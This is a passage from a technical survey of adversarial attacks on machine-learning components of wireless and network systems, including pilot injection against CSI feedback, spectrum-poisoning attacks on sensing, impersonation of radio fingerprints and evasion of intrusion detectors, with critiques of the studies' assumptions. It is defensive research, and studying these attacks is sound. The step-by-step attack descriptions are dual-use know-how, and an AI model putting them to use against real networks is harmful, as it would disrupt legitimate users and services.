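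The test conditions still favoured the attacker. Sandler and colleagues computed the perturbations on the same classifier they attacked. They also connected the two radios' clocks with a cable to remove frequency offset, which Flowers and colleagues had found to weaken attacks. Without the cable, two oscillators that differ by one part per million would drift about half a cycle out of phase during a single 1,024-sample input at 10 million samples per second. The signals also travelled only a few metres in a laboratory, where the channel is steadier than on a city street with moving people and vehicles.

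Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly widened the range of signals and attacks. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) studies self-disguise against an eavesdropper with a ResNet18 classifier, using HisarMod2019.1, a dataset of 26 formats. Flowers and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that a radio's input stage rejects energy outside the signal's band and may remove part of a perturbation before it reaches a classifier. *Dual-Domain Constraints* addresses this weakness by considering the perturbation's spectrum as well as its waveform and including a filter in the tests. *SATversary* (2025) applies gradient-designed jamming, which earlier researchers had demonstrated on a modulation classifier and an aviation protocol, to systems that recognise satellites by their signals. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) carries out the attack during training,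 with distortions from radio hardware as the trigger.

The models and data used in experiments have changed less. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) still uses VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a, and computes its universal perturbations from 50 signals at 10 dB, much as Sadeghi and Larsson did seven years earlier. This makes results easy to compare across the years, but tests on synthetic signals of 128 samples each are weak evidence of how a modern monitoring station would perform against a transmitter across town.

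## Attacks on learned receivers, channel feedback, beam selection and power control

A modulation classifier is either right or wrong. A channel estimator is always slightly wrong, and an attacker tries to make it worse. The usual measure of the damage is the normalised mean square error (NMSE), which compares the energy of the error with the energy of the true channel:

NMSE = 10·log₁₀( average of ‖H − Ĥ‖² / ‖H‖² ) dB

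Here H is the true channel and Ĥ is the model's version of it. A model that output only zeros would score 0 dB.

Operators care about throughput, and NMSE is only a rough guide to it. If a model outputs 2H, the error is as large as the channel, so the NMSE is 0 dB. The base station still aims its beam perfectly, because doubling every antenna weight does not change the beam's direction. The all-zeros model also scores 0 dB, but its output gives the base station no beam direction. Researchers therefore often add the squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS), which ignores scale, or the data rate that the resulting beam achieves. For models that decode messages, they measure the block error rate, the fraction of messages decoded incorrectly.

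### Pilot injection against channel feedback

An attacker can corrupt a phone's channel report without touching the report itself, by transmitting while the phone measures the pilots. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulate this attack from the attacker's antennas to the base station's reconstruction:

1. **Pilots.** The base station's 32 antennas share 1,024 subcarriers (narrow frequency slots), and each antenna sends known symbols on 32 of its own. The attacker transmits on the same subcarriers at the same moment. The phone receives y = Bh + i + w, where h is the channel, B describes the pilots, w is noise and i is the attacker's signal after passing through its own channel to the phone.
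2. **Channel estimate.** The phone computes a linear estimate from y, using a fixed matrix K that reflects how channels usually behave. Because the estimate is linear, the attacker shifts it by exactly K·i, whatever the true channel is.
3. **Encoder.** The phone rewrites the estimate in terms of direction and delay, which gives 1,728 real numbers. A neural network compresses these to 104.
4. **Quantised bits.** The phone rounds each of the 104 numbers to one of four levels, so the report is 208 bits long.
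5. **Decoder.** A second network at the base station reconstructs the channel from the 208 bits, and the base station aims its beam accordingly.

A checksum and retransmissions ensure that the base station receives the 208 bits the phone sent. But the attack happens before the phone computes the checksum, so the bits already describe the wrong channel and the check passes. A digital signature would miss the attack for the same reason.

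Zhai and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the encoder, decoder, estimator and pilots. The attacker does not know the current channel between the base station and the phone, and knows only the statistics of its own channel to the phone. It trains a generator offline to turn random numbers into transmissions that maximise the error at the end of step 5.

The results below assume a transmit PSR of −4 dB, meaning the attacker's total transmitted energy is 4 dB below that of the pilots. They also assume a Rician factor of 10 dB, so the direct path from attacker to phone carries ten times as much power as all the reflected paths combined.

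| Signal sent by the attacker | NMSE at phone (dB) | NMSE at base station (dB) | SGCS | Rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 | −10.83 | 0.921 | 3.290 |
| Gaussian interference | −16.30 | −10.31 | 0.911 | 3.277 |
| Noise aimed along the direct path | −2.73 | −4.45 | 0.728 | 2.988 |
| Perturbation designed to maximise the phone's estimation error | 5.63 | −1.82 | 0.570 | 2.662 |
| Trained generator | 2.80 | 0.84 | 0.485 | 2.429 |

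The generator raises the base station's error to 0.84 dB, which is higher than an output of all zeros would give, while Gaussian interference with the same transmitted energy leaves it at −10.31 dB. The generator also cuts the data rate by 26%.

Part of this gap arises because the attacker aims its signal, while the Gaussian interference is not aimed. The attacker has 32 antennas and knows the direction of the direct path, so it can raise its received power by up to 15 dB. The pilots do not get this gain because each one is sent from a single antenna. The simulation gives both links the same average gain, so a signal sent with 4 dB less power than the pilots would reach the phone roughly 10 dB stronger than them. Noise aimed along the direct path is a fairer comparison because it reaches the phone with almost the same energy as the generator's signal. Aiming the noise accounts for about half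 of the gap in decibels, and the generator's waveform accounts for the remaining 5.3 dB.

A larger error at the phone did not always mean a larger error at the base station. The perturbation aimed at the phone's estimate produced nearly 3 dB more error at the phone than the generator did, but the base station's reconstruction was better than under the generator's attack. The encoder and decoder have learned the structure of real channels, and they probably discard much of an error that does not resemble a real channel.

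The attack depends heavily on the direct path. Without one, the generator's error at the base station was only −8.59 dB. An attacker who knew its exact channel to the phone reached 1.27 dB in the same conditions, but that channel is hard to learn because the phone transmits on a different frequency from the one under attack. An attacker listening to the phone would therefore measure the wrong channel. The base station relies on the phone's reports for the same reason. Even the "statistical" attacker knows the phase of the direct path, which a few centimetres of movement would change. Zhai and colleagues tested how well the attack transfers between channels with different Rician factors, but not how errors in this phase affect it.

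### Retraining the feedback network

As a defence, Zhai and colleagues use alternating adversarial training. They leave the phone's estimator alone and train the encoder and decoder against a generator that keeps learning too. Each round updates the generator twice to increase the error, then updates the encoder and decoder once to reduce

λ·(error without attack) + (1 − λ)·(error under attack)

with λ = 0.5 in the main tests. They then freeze the defended model and train a new attack against it.

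Against these re-optimised attacks, the defence lowered the NMSE by 2.40 to 3.79 dB across six combinations of channel type and attack power. Under the conditions in the table above, the defended model's NMSE was −3.55 dB against the original attack and −2.31 dB against the re-optimised one, so testing with the original attack alone would have overstated the benefit by more than 1 dB.

The improvement is modest. The error of −2.31 dB is still far above the −10.83 dB without an attack, and the data rate rose only from 2.429 to 2.586 bit/s/Hz, which recovers less than a fifth of the loss. Zhai and colleagues also trained a separate model for each channel type and attack power, but a real operator would not know either in advance. The upper end of the range is uncertain because it comes from tests at a PSR of 0 dB, where the undefended model's error varied widely over three training runs.

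Simpler training methods reduced the error under attack much less than alternating training did. With the same amount of further training for every model, the NMSE under a re-optimised attack was 2.46 dB with no defence, 2.32 dB after training with Gaussian noise, 1.15 dB after training against a fixed generator and −2.25 dB after alternating training. Further training without a defence improved the model's accuracy on clean pilots but apparently made it easier to attack, since the same design's NMSE had been 0.84 dB before.

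At a PSR of 0 dB, training only on attacked pilots (λ = 0) gave a lower NMSE under attack than λ = 0.5 (−0.72 dB compared with 1.31 dB), but 17% less beamforming throughput (1.871 compared with 2.266 bit/s/Hz). One likely reason is that a decoder can reduce its squared error by shrinking its output towards zero when its estimate is uncertain, which does not improve the beam's direction. Training with λ = 0 also made the model much worse on clean pilots, with an NMSE of −5.89 dB instead of −12.70 dB.

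### Perturbing the report or a learned estimator

The earlier attack by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, targeted the report in transit. The phone uses analogue feedback, transmitting the encoder's output as continuous values rather than bits. The white-box attacker computes one fixed perturbation in advance, and the simulation adds it directly to these values without modelling a channel from the attacker.

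A perturbation with a thousandth of the report's power (−30 dB) did serious damage, even though Liu and colleagues had trained their models with channel noise as a precaution. The attack raised the NMSE by 8.94 dB in models trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and by 14.03 dB in those trained at 20 dB. Training with noise worked well against random jamming. Models that compressed the channel more heavily were slightly harder to attack, perhaps because their decoders rely less on the input and more on what they learned in training.

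Digital reports seem harder to attack. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues that found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective in the conditions it tested. This makes the pilots a more attractive target.

Pilots are also a natural target when the phone or base station replaces the linear estimator with a neural network. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* includes a neural receiver that recovers the transmitted data directly from 256 numbers, half from a block of pilots and half from a block of data. In a working system, an error-correcting decoder would follow the receiver and could correct some of the errors caused by an attack.

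*Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) tests a different defence, in which a second network is trained on the softened outputs of the first. It measures the mean squared error of a learned estimator under five standard attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The network it describes ends in a softmax layer, whose outputs are all positive and add up to 1. Channel coefficients don't have these constraints, so softmax is an odd choice for estimating them, and it makes the errors hard to compare with those of other estimators.

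### End-to-end autoencoders

An end-to-end autoencoder replaces the transmitter and receiver with two neural networks trained together. The encoder maps one of M = 2ᵏ messages to a short sequence of complex symbols, and the decoder estimates the message from the received symbols. The networks learn the constellation and error-correcting code during training instead of using ones chosen by a human.

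*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019) found that small perturbations could raise an autoencoder's block error rate by orders of magnitude. A conventional link with BPSK, a Hamming code and maximum-likelihood decoding was more robust to both the perturbations and jamming. Both systems were tested over a channel that added only noise. The paper suggests adversarial training as a defence but notes that an attacker could craft new perturbations against the retrained system. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) also studies autoencoders over a noise-only channel and proposes a design meant to resist such attacks.

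Newer attacks need less knowledge of the target. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) searches for perturbations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines the best ones and makes random changes. The white-box version starts from a mixture of random and gradient-based candidates and generally did more damage than the attacks used for comparison. The black-box version attacks several surrogate autoencoders at once, exchanges candidates between the searches and combines the results into one perturbation for the unknown target.

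Ho and colleagues call these attacks physical, but their model leaves out the attacker's channel. The receiver gets x + n + p, where p is the perturbation exactly as the attacker designed it. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that also needs no knowledge of the target. It reports higher block error rates than existing attacks cause over noise-only, Rayleigh and high-speed-railway channels.

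In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare 17 earlier attack studies and find that only four model the attacker's channel. Their own simulation includes it, with path loss, fading and correlation between the attacker's antennas. Each of four attackers has 16 antennas and targets a different receiver, but every receiver also picks up stray signals from the other three attackers, which could reveal the attack. One neural network uses the receivers' positions to set the attackers' power and limit this leakage. A second generates the perturbations, using the attack channel and beam weights as inputs, and learns to make the attacked signal resemble a clean one.

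The attacker's central controller has the receivers' positions, estimates of every attack channel and the noise level, and all the radios are synchronised. With these advantages, the method caused decoding failures more often and more consistently than five other attacks.

Jiang and colleagues call the attack undetectable because it leaves the waveform closer to the clean one, in Euclidean distance, than the other five methods do. A real receiver could not make this comparison because it never sees the clean waveform, but it could notice other signs, such as a sudden rise in failed blocks on a channel that otherwise looks good. The evidence supports the claim that the perturbations are small for the damage they do. Finding out whether they would escape a detector requires testing them against one.

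### Semantic communication

Semantic communication sends what the receiver needs for a task instead of an exact copy of the bits. In the most common design, one neural network turns an image directly into channel symbols and another turns the received symbols back into an image. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* that this makes the link less fragile than a conventional one, although many researchers had assumed it would be more fragile.

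Their argument starts from G, the most that the decoder's output can change per unit of change in its input. An attack with power ρ can then move the reconstruction by at most G√ρ. If D₀ is the squared error from channel noise alone, an attacker who wants a squared error of D* needs

ρ ≥ (√D* − √D₀)² / G²

so a smaller G makes the attack more expensive. Zhang and colleagues say that training with channel noise makes G small, because a decoder that overreacts to its input would perform badly in noise.

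This last step is weaker than it looks, because noise spreads its power over all directions and so tests the decoder's average sensitivity, while G depends on the single worst direction. In their image link, which uses 768 symbols, a decoder could be insensitive in 767 directions and very sensitive in one, and noise would put only 1/768 of its power there. The survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) likewise warns that robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to structured attacks, and the noise-trained models of Liu and colleagues are an example.

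The case therefore rests mainly on experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared a semantic link with a conventional one that compresses the image and protects it with a standard error-correcting (LDPC) code. They gave both links the same bandwidth and transmit power and designed a strong white-box attack for each, in which the attacker sees the received signal and adds a perturbation directly to it. The attack on the conventional link finds the bits where the code's structure is weakest and concentrates power on them. The attacker needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power (about 12 dB) to cause the same distortion on the semantic link, which had no added defence.

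The chosen level of distortion probably favours the semantic link. For images, the target was a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, or a typical pixel error of about 18% of the full brightness range. A conventional link tends to deliver the image intact until its decoder fails and then lose most of it at once, so ruining the image takes little more power than damaging it at all. A semantic link degrades gradually, so an attacker who wanted only moderate damage would need less power against it, and its advantage could shrink or disappear.

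This may also explain part of the conflict with the 2019 autoencoder result, in which the conventional link performed better. Block error rate counts a nearly correct message as an error, so it doesn't capture the benefit of degrading gradually.

Attackers can also exploit the protocol of a semantic link. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* describes an attacker who degrades the meaning of a message, but too little to trigger a retransmission or fallback mode. As in pilot injection, the lower layers detect no error. Proposed defences include training on a mixture of clean and attacked signals, and ensembles that combine several models with an attack detector.

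### Beam selection

Beam selection can be a classification task, but accuracy as a metric gives every wrong choice the same weight, even though the consequences differ. Choosing the second-best beam hardly matters if it is only half a decibel weaker than the best, while choosing a beam that points the other way can cut the connection.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction* (2021) presents an attack on a classifier that selects a beam when a phone joins the network. The attack sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy and could make it choose the worst beam. Zhai and colleagues count this among the attacks that account for propagation.

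Related studies treat beam prediction as regression, with a model that outputs several numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (2021) applies the fast gradient sign method to simulated data from a street intersection, with limits of 0.01 to 0.1 on the change to each input number. These limits do not correspond to any transmitter power.

The defences in this group need stronger tests. *Security Concerns on Machine Learning Solutions for 6G Networks* (2021) concludes that adversarial training protects the model against the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation* (Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues, 2022) reports that both adversarial training and distillation are effective. Neither result shows how well the defences would work against an attack optimised for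 the defended model.

### Power allocation

A power-allocation model sets how much power each base station uses for each user. The exact calculation is slow, so the model is a neural network trained to approximate it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) shows that white-box attacks on the network's inputs can make up to 86% of its solutions infeasible, meaning that they violate a constraint such as a base station's power limit.

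Universal perturbations were less effective, but they need no knowledge of the current input. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates of up to 60% for white-box attacks and 40% for black-box attacks.

These attacks change the model's input directly rather than through a radio channel. The attacker therefore needs another way to alter the input, such as sending false location reports if the model relies on users' positions.

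A base station can also catch an infeasible solution easily by adding up the requested powers and comparing the total with its limit. It can then scale the powers down or return to the slower calculation. A solution that stays within every limit but gives the wrong users too little power is harder to catch. The 86% success rate is based on infeasibility and leaves out this harm, so it could overstate the danger to a network that checks its outputs and understate the danger to individual users.

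Researchers have tried to make the model more robust. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) reports that adversarial training significantly improved robustness to white-box and black-box versions of three gradient attacks. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) proposes denoising autoencoders, networks meant to clean the inputs before the model uses them.

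When a study edits inputs directly, its perturbation budget can also look smaller than it is. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) attacked a linear model that predicts signal loss between a base station and its users. A change of apparently 10⁻¹⁰ per input raised the mean squared error by a third, from 38.51 to 51.40. But one input was received power in watts, which can be around 10⁻¹⁰, so the change to that input may have been as large as the value itself. Their detector found 98% of the altered records, but they had trained it on examples of the same attack.

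## Attacks on spectrum sensing, device identification and Wi-Fi sensing

Radios also use learned models to sense their surroundings. In spectrum sensing, a model decides whether a frequency is free. In radio fingerprinting, it recognises a device by the traces that small hardware imperfections, such as a slightly fast oscillator, leave in all its transmissions. In Wi-Fi sensing, it infers what people are doing, or who they are, from how their bodies alter the CSI between two Wi-Fi devices.

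An attacker may want to impersonate someone else, avoid recognition or disrupt the labelling of other people's signals. Impersonation is a targeted attack because the model must output one chosen identity, such as a device with access to a private network. Avoidance and disruption succeed with any incorrect label, so both can be written as f(x + δ) ≠ y. However, a device avoiding recognition can alter its own transmission, while a disruptor has to add a perturbation to a signal that someone else is sending.

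### Transmitting while a radio listens

Spectrum sensing is already used in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a US band around 3.5 GHz that commercial networks share with naval radar. *PERFECT* (2026) describes how coastal sensors monitor the band for radar pulses, which are short and hard to distinguish from strong 4G and 5G signals. The sensors report to a central system that grants commercial users access. According to *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (2025), US rules require the sensors to detect 99% of radar pulses at a signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio of 20 dB. The paper proposes a learned detector that works down to −5 dB.

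A false alarm in such a system leaves a free frequency unused. A missed detection lets a radio transmit over someone with a better right to the frequency. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated an attack that can cause either error. Their transmitter divides time into slots and spends the first 10% of each one sensing. The attack then works as follows:

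1. The transmitter measures the power on the channel. A neural network labels the slot idle or busy from the ten latest readings, and the transmitter sends data only in idle slots.
2. The attacker listens for the short acknowledgements that follow successful transmissions. It trains its own network to predict, from its own power readings, which slots will end in one.
3. In those slots, the attacker transmits during the sensing period. The transmitter measures a busy channel and stays silent.

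The transmitter successfully used 95 of 96 idle slots without the attack and 3 with it. A jammer that attacked the data itself, with the same energy budget, reduced the number to 40. This comparison favours the jammer, because the budget was enough to transmit in every sensing period, while the attacker's network flagged only about a fifth of slots.

This is an evasion attack, but it does not exploit a weakness specific to neural networks. The attacker's signal reaches the transmitter at about five times the noise power on average, so a radio that only compared received power with a low threshold would also stay silent. Machine learning mainly helps the attacker choose which slots to attack.

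The same brief transmissions become a poisoning attack if the transmitter retrains on its readings. In the simulation, the transmitter learns afterwards whether each slot was really idle. The attacker's signal therefore produces training examples with high power and the label "idle", and the retrained network sometimes treats a busy channel as free. After the attacker stopped, the transmitter sent data in 69 busy slots, compared with 2 before. Its throughput fell only to 87%, but the share of its transmissions that succeeded dropped from 97% to 61%. In a band shared with radar, transmitting in busy slots would be worse than wasting spectrum, which is the effect of the evasion attack. But the poisoning depends on the true labels. A transmitter that labelled slots from its own readings would record the attacked ones as busy and probably learn nothing harmful.

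As a defence, Sagduyu and colleagues had the transmitter make deliberate mistakes in slots where its network was most confident, to spoil the attacker's training data. At the best setting, throughput recovered from 3% to 76%. But only 18% of transmissions succeeded, so the radio was transmitting in about 400 of 500 slots. Transmitting in every slot, whatever the sensors detected, would have given about 99% throughput, with 19% of transmissions succeeding. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest having the receiver send false acknowledgements instead, which would cause less interference. An attacker who knew about either defence could stop predicting and transmit in every sensing period.

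### Falsified reports from several sensors

Some networks combine readings from many sensors at a fusion centre, which then announces whether the channel is free. An attacker who controls a few sensors can send false reports. In *When Attackers Meet AI* (2019), the attacker records sensor reports and the announced decisions, uses them to train a surrogate of the fusion centre, and looks for the smallest change to its own reports that would reverse the decision. Because the decisions are public, the attacker can query the fusion centre by sending reports and observing the results, which most radio models don't allow.

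*Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (2024) describes the false reports as x + δ, the usual form of an evasion attack, whereas Sagduyu and colleagues list falsified sensing data under poisoning in their 2020 research overview. Both labels can apply, because a false report that changes the current decision is evasion, and it is also poisoning if the fusion centre trains on it and later decisions are affected.

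### Radio fingerprints

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attacked classifiers that tell apart ten devices that transmit over LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system. They tested a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU). Without an attack, each network correctly identified the device that sent more than 92% of packets. The devices stood two metres from the receiver in an office, with a clear line of sight.

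The classifiers take spectrograms as input, which show a signal's power by frequency and time. These spectrograms are processed to remove most of the channel's effect. Ma and colleagues added the perturbations to the processed spectrograms in software, so the PSRs below apply at the classifier's input and do not correspond to a transmitter's power.

| Attack on the CNN | PSR (dB) | Success rate |
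|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, any wrong device | −54 | 87.2% |
| PGD, any wrong device | −54 | 96.2% |
| PGD, one chosen device | −30 | 21.3% |
| PGD, one chosen device | −25 | 71.6% |
| PGD, one chosen device | −5 | 98.9% |
| Universal perturbation, unknown model and devices | −18 | 81.7% |

The −54 dB figures need some caution because the same untargeted PGD attack was apparently slightly less successful at −30 dB, with 250 times the power. At −30 dB, it left the CNN with 5.2% accuracy, a success rate of 94.8%.

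Impersonating a chosen device took much more power than causing any error. The 21.3% at −30 dB may also overstate the attack's success, because the formula for the success rate seems to include the chosen device's own packets, which would account for about 10% with no attack. Every test packet came from a device the classifier was trained to recognise, so the results show one legitimate device passing as another. They don't cover an intruder with an unfamiliar radio, which the classifier would identify as one of the ten devices even without a perturbation, because it has no label for unknown devices. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (2021) studies impersonation by an outsider, who uses a generative network to produce whole signals that pass a base station's classifier.

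At high power, the universal perturbations made every packet look as if it came from the same device. Their success rate levelled off at 90% because that device's own packets were still labelled correctly. The attacker did not choose which device it was, so these perturbations suit disruption better than impersonation.

LoRa also gives an attacker unusually long to act. Each packet opens with eight identical symbols, each lasting about a millisecond at these settings. Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses two of them to synchronise, waits up to another millisecond and perturbs the rest. The 81.7% result is for an attack with this late start, a surrogate of a different type (a GRU) and training data from ten other devices. Noise of the same power caused almost no errors.

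The transmission itself remains untested. The power of two overlapping signals is not generally the sum of their separate powers, so transmitting a signal whose spectrogram is δ will not generally make the receiver compute x + δ.

### Wi-Fi sensing with and without signal constraints

A Wi-Fi receiver computes CSI for every subcarrier and antenna pair, and a person walking or falling changes these values over time. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tested how easily an attacker can mislead models trained on such data. They attacked five types of model on four datasets. Two datasets came from a laboratory and two from everyday settings with commercial devices, and each source had one dataset for recognising activities and one for recognising people.

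The attacks change the CSI after the receiver computes it and before the classifier uses it. A laboratory sample contains 85,500 numbers, and an unconstrained attack can change each one independently. Real channels vary more smoothly, so Gopalakrishnan and Hailes reran every attack with limits on the shape of the perturbation.

The spectral constraint spreads each change over neighbouring subcarriers. It multiplies the perturbation by a matrix with entries such as

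Cᵢⱼ = exp( −(2π·τ·|fᵢ − fⱼ|)² )

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the frequencies of two subcarriers and τ measures how far apart in time the echoes arrive. If τ is 50 nanoseconds and subcarriers are 312.5 kHz apart, the entry is 0.99 for neighbours and 0.02 for subcarriers 20 places apart. The temporal constraint averages the perturbation over nearby moments, because people move slowly compared with the rate of measurement. The cross-antenna constraint measures how the clean signals at different antennas vary together and gives the perturbation a similar pattern. A further penalty discourages samples that look statistically unlike clean CSI, and a final step enforces the energy limit.

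The table gives success rates averaged across the five networks. The rates for the input-specific and transfer attacks are also averaged over PSRs from −40 to −5 dB at the classifier's input, while those for the universal attack are for a PSR of −10 dB.

| Task and setting | Constraints | Input-specific | Transfer from a surrogate | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, laboratory | No | 53.5% | 8.8% | 59.1% |
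| Activities, laboratory | Yes | 27.1% | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Activities, everyday | No | 75.4% | 14.4% | 72.3% |
| Activities, everyday | Yes | 19.3% | 5.0% | 20.5% |
| People, laboratory | No | 8.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| People, laboratory | Yes | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| People, everyday | No | 2.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| People, everyday | Yes | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For activity recognition, the constraints cut the success rate of input-specific attacks by between half and three quarters. For one LSTM-based model on everyday data, the rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%. The unconstrained rate shows that harmful inputs exist close to the clean ones, but not that anyone could produce them with a radio. Malware on the sensing device could make such precise changes, but it would not need to, because it could probably replace the classifier's output too.

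The lower figure wasn't measured in a radio attack either, and the simulation leaves out the attacker's channel and timing errors and the receiver's automatic gain control, all of which could reduce success further. However, a transmitter can send a different value on every subcarrier, so the spectral constraint partly describes what looks natural rather than what is possible. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite earlier work that corrupted CSI by modifying the known symbols at the start of Wi-Fi packets.

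The way the attack applies the constraints may also weaken it. A true projection leaves an allowed perturbation unchanged, but the algorithm averages the perturbation at every step, which alters it even when it is already smooth. A stronger test would optimise a free signal z and smooth it once to obtain δ.

### Activities, people and model size

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that person recognition is inherently harder to attack than activity recognition. Their experiments cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the attack's goal, because they used untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted attacks on person recognition. The goal alone can have a large effect. In the fingerprint study, PGD at −30 dB succeeded 94.8% of the time when any wrong label counted, but 21.3% of the time when the attack had to produce a chosen label. Testing an untargeted attack on person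 recognition would settle whether the task itself is harder to attack.

For people on everyday data, the attack succeeded more often with the constraints (5.4%) than without them (2.2%). An unconstrained attacker can use every perturbation available to a constrained one, so this result also suggests that the unconstrained attack missed perturbations that would have worked.

Robustness did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Attacks on the multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, had the lowest average success rate on all four datasets. It was also the largest or joint largest model, with 11 to 96 million parameters. LeNet, the smallest network, was by far the easiest to attack when the task was recognising people in the laboratory.

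Even the perceptron's robustness is doubtful. On laboratory activities, input-specific attacks succeeded against it only 4.2% of the time on average, with little variation between settings, while universal perturbations succeeded 34.3% of the time. An attacker who can tailor a perturbation to each input can also use the universal one, so input-specific attacks should succeed at least as often. Unless the two tests counted success differently, the input-specific search missed perturbations that would have worked, possibly because the model's gradients gave poor directions.

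### Adversarial training and smoothing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested adversarial training, which only slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. For activity recognition, the retrained models averaged 95.2% accuracy in the laboratory and 84.4% on everyday data, compared with F1 scores (a related measure) of about 97% and 87% before. The training required a lot of computation, with up to 300 gradient steps to generate each perturbation.

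Under a stronger attack at −10 dB, accuracy on activities was 36.3% in the laboratory and 9.0% on everyday data. Random guessing among the five activities would score 20%. The laboratory figure is an average over models that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 41 points. The test was harsh, because the perturbations had ten times the energy of those the models had trained against. Without results for undefended models under the same attack, it is unclear how much this training improved accuracy.

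After adversarial training, the models for recognising people had a robust accuracy of 99.9% on laboratory data and 98.5% on everyday data. Both figures are higher than the same models' clean accuracy (95.8% and 97.6%), which is impossible if robust accuracy means the share of inputs still labelled correctly under attack. The test probably counted every failed impersonation as a success for the defence, even when the model misidentified the person.

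Randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, did better on everyday activities, with 22.5% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 77.8%. It also provides a mathematical guarantee. Certified accuracy on laboratory activities was 82.1%, compared with 28.6% under the actual attack, but the guarantee covers much smaller perturbations. It holds up to an average length of 0.59, while a PSR of −10 dB allows a length of roughly 90 if the inputs have unit variance.

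## Evading intrusion detectors and traffic classifiers

The Wi-Fi attacks in the previous section changed the CSI after the receiver had computed it, which few attackers could do. Most published attacks on intrusion detectors have the same weakness. They edit the numbers that describe a connection, but an intruder normally controls only the packets.

An intruder usually wants the detector to label malicious traffic as harmless. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) also considers the opposite goal, which is to get ordinary traffic flagged. If a network automatically blocks everything its detector flags, an attacker can use this to cut off legitimate users.

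### From packets to a verdict

Kumar and colleagues describe a typical learned detector as having three parts. A flow collector groups packets into flows, each containing the traffic between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol. A feature extractor then turns each flow into a row of numbers, such as its duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, the smallest and largest packet sizes, and the average time between packets. CICFlowMeter, a common extractor, computes about 80 of these. Finally, a model labels the row malicious or harmless.

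Let z be the packets of a flow, φ the extractor and f the model, so the verdict is f(φ(z)). A feature-space attack starts from the row x = φ(z) and looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) = harmless

A problem-space attack changes the packets themselves through some transformation T, so that

f(φ(T(z))) = harmless, while T(z) still does what the intruder wants

Solving the first problem may not help with the second. The feature extractor discards most of the information in the packets, so an attacker cannot simply invert it, and many feature vectors do not correspond to any flow.

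Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a problem-space attack. Their experiments were on Android malware, but the constraints carry over to traffic:

1. Available transformations: the attacker can only make changes that are physically possible. An intruder can pad a packet but cannot shorten the server's replies at will.
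2. Preserved meaning: the traffic must still carry out the attack.
3. Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever happens to the traffic before classification. An intruder might add packets with wrong checksums, which the target computer ignores, but a firewall that discards such packets would undo the change.
4. Plausibility: the result must not look obviously artificial to someone who inspects it.

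### What padding, delay and added packets can change

A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If an attack changes the mean to 450 but leaves both totals unchanged, no real flow can have the resulting features, because 10 packets with a mean of 450 bytes add up to 4,500 bytes. An intruder can reach a mean of 450 by adding two 200-byte packets, but this raises the totals to 12 packets and 5,400 bytes.

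| Change | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Duration (s) | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 2 | 2,500 |
| Pad every packet by 50 bytes | 10 | 5,500 | 550 | 2 | 2,750 |
| Spread the packets over 4 seconds | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 4 | 1,250 |
| Add two 200-byte packets within the 2 seconds | 12 | 5,400 | 450 | 2 | 2,700 |
| Edit only the mean (impossible) | 10 | 5,000 | 450 | 2 | 2,500 |

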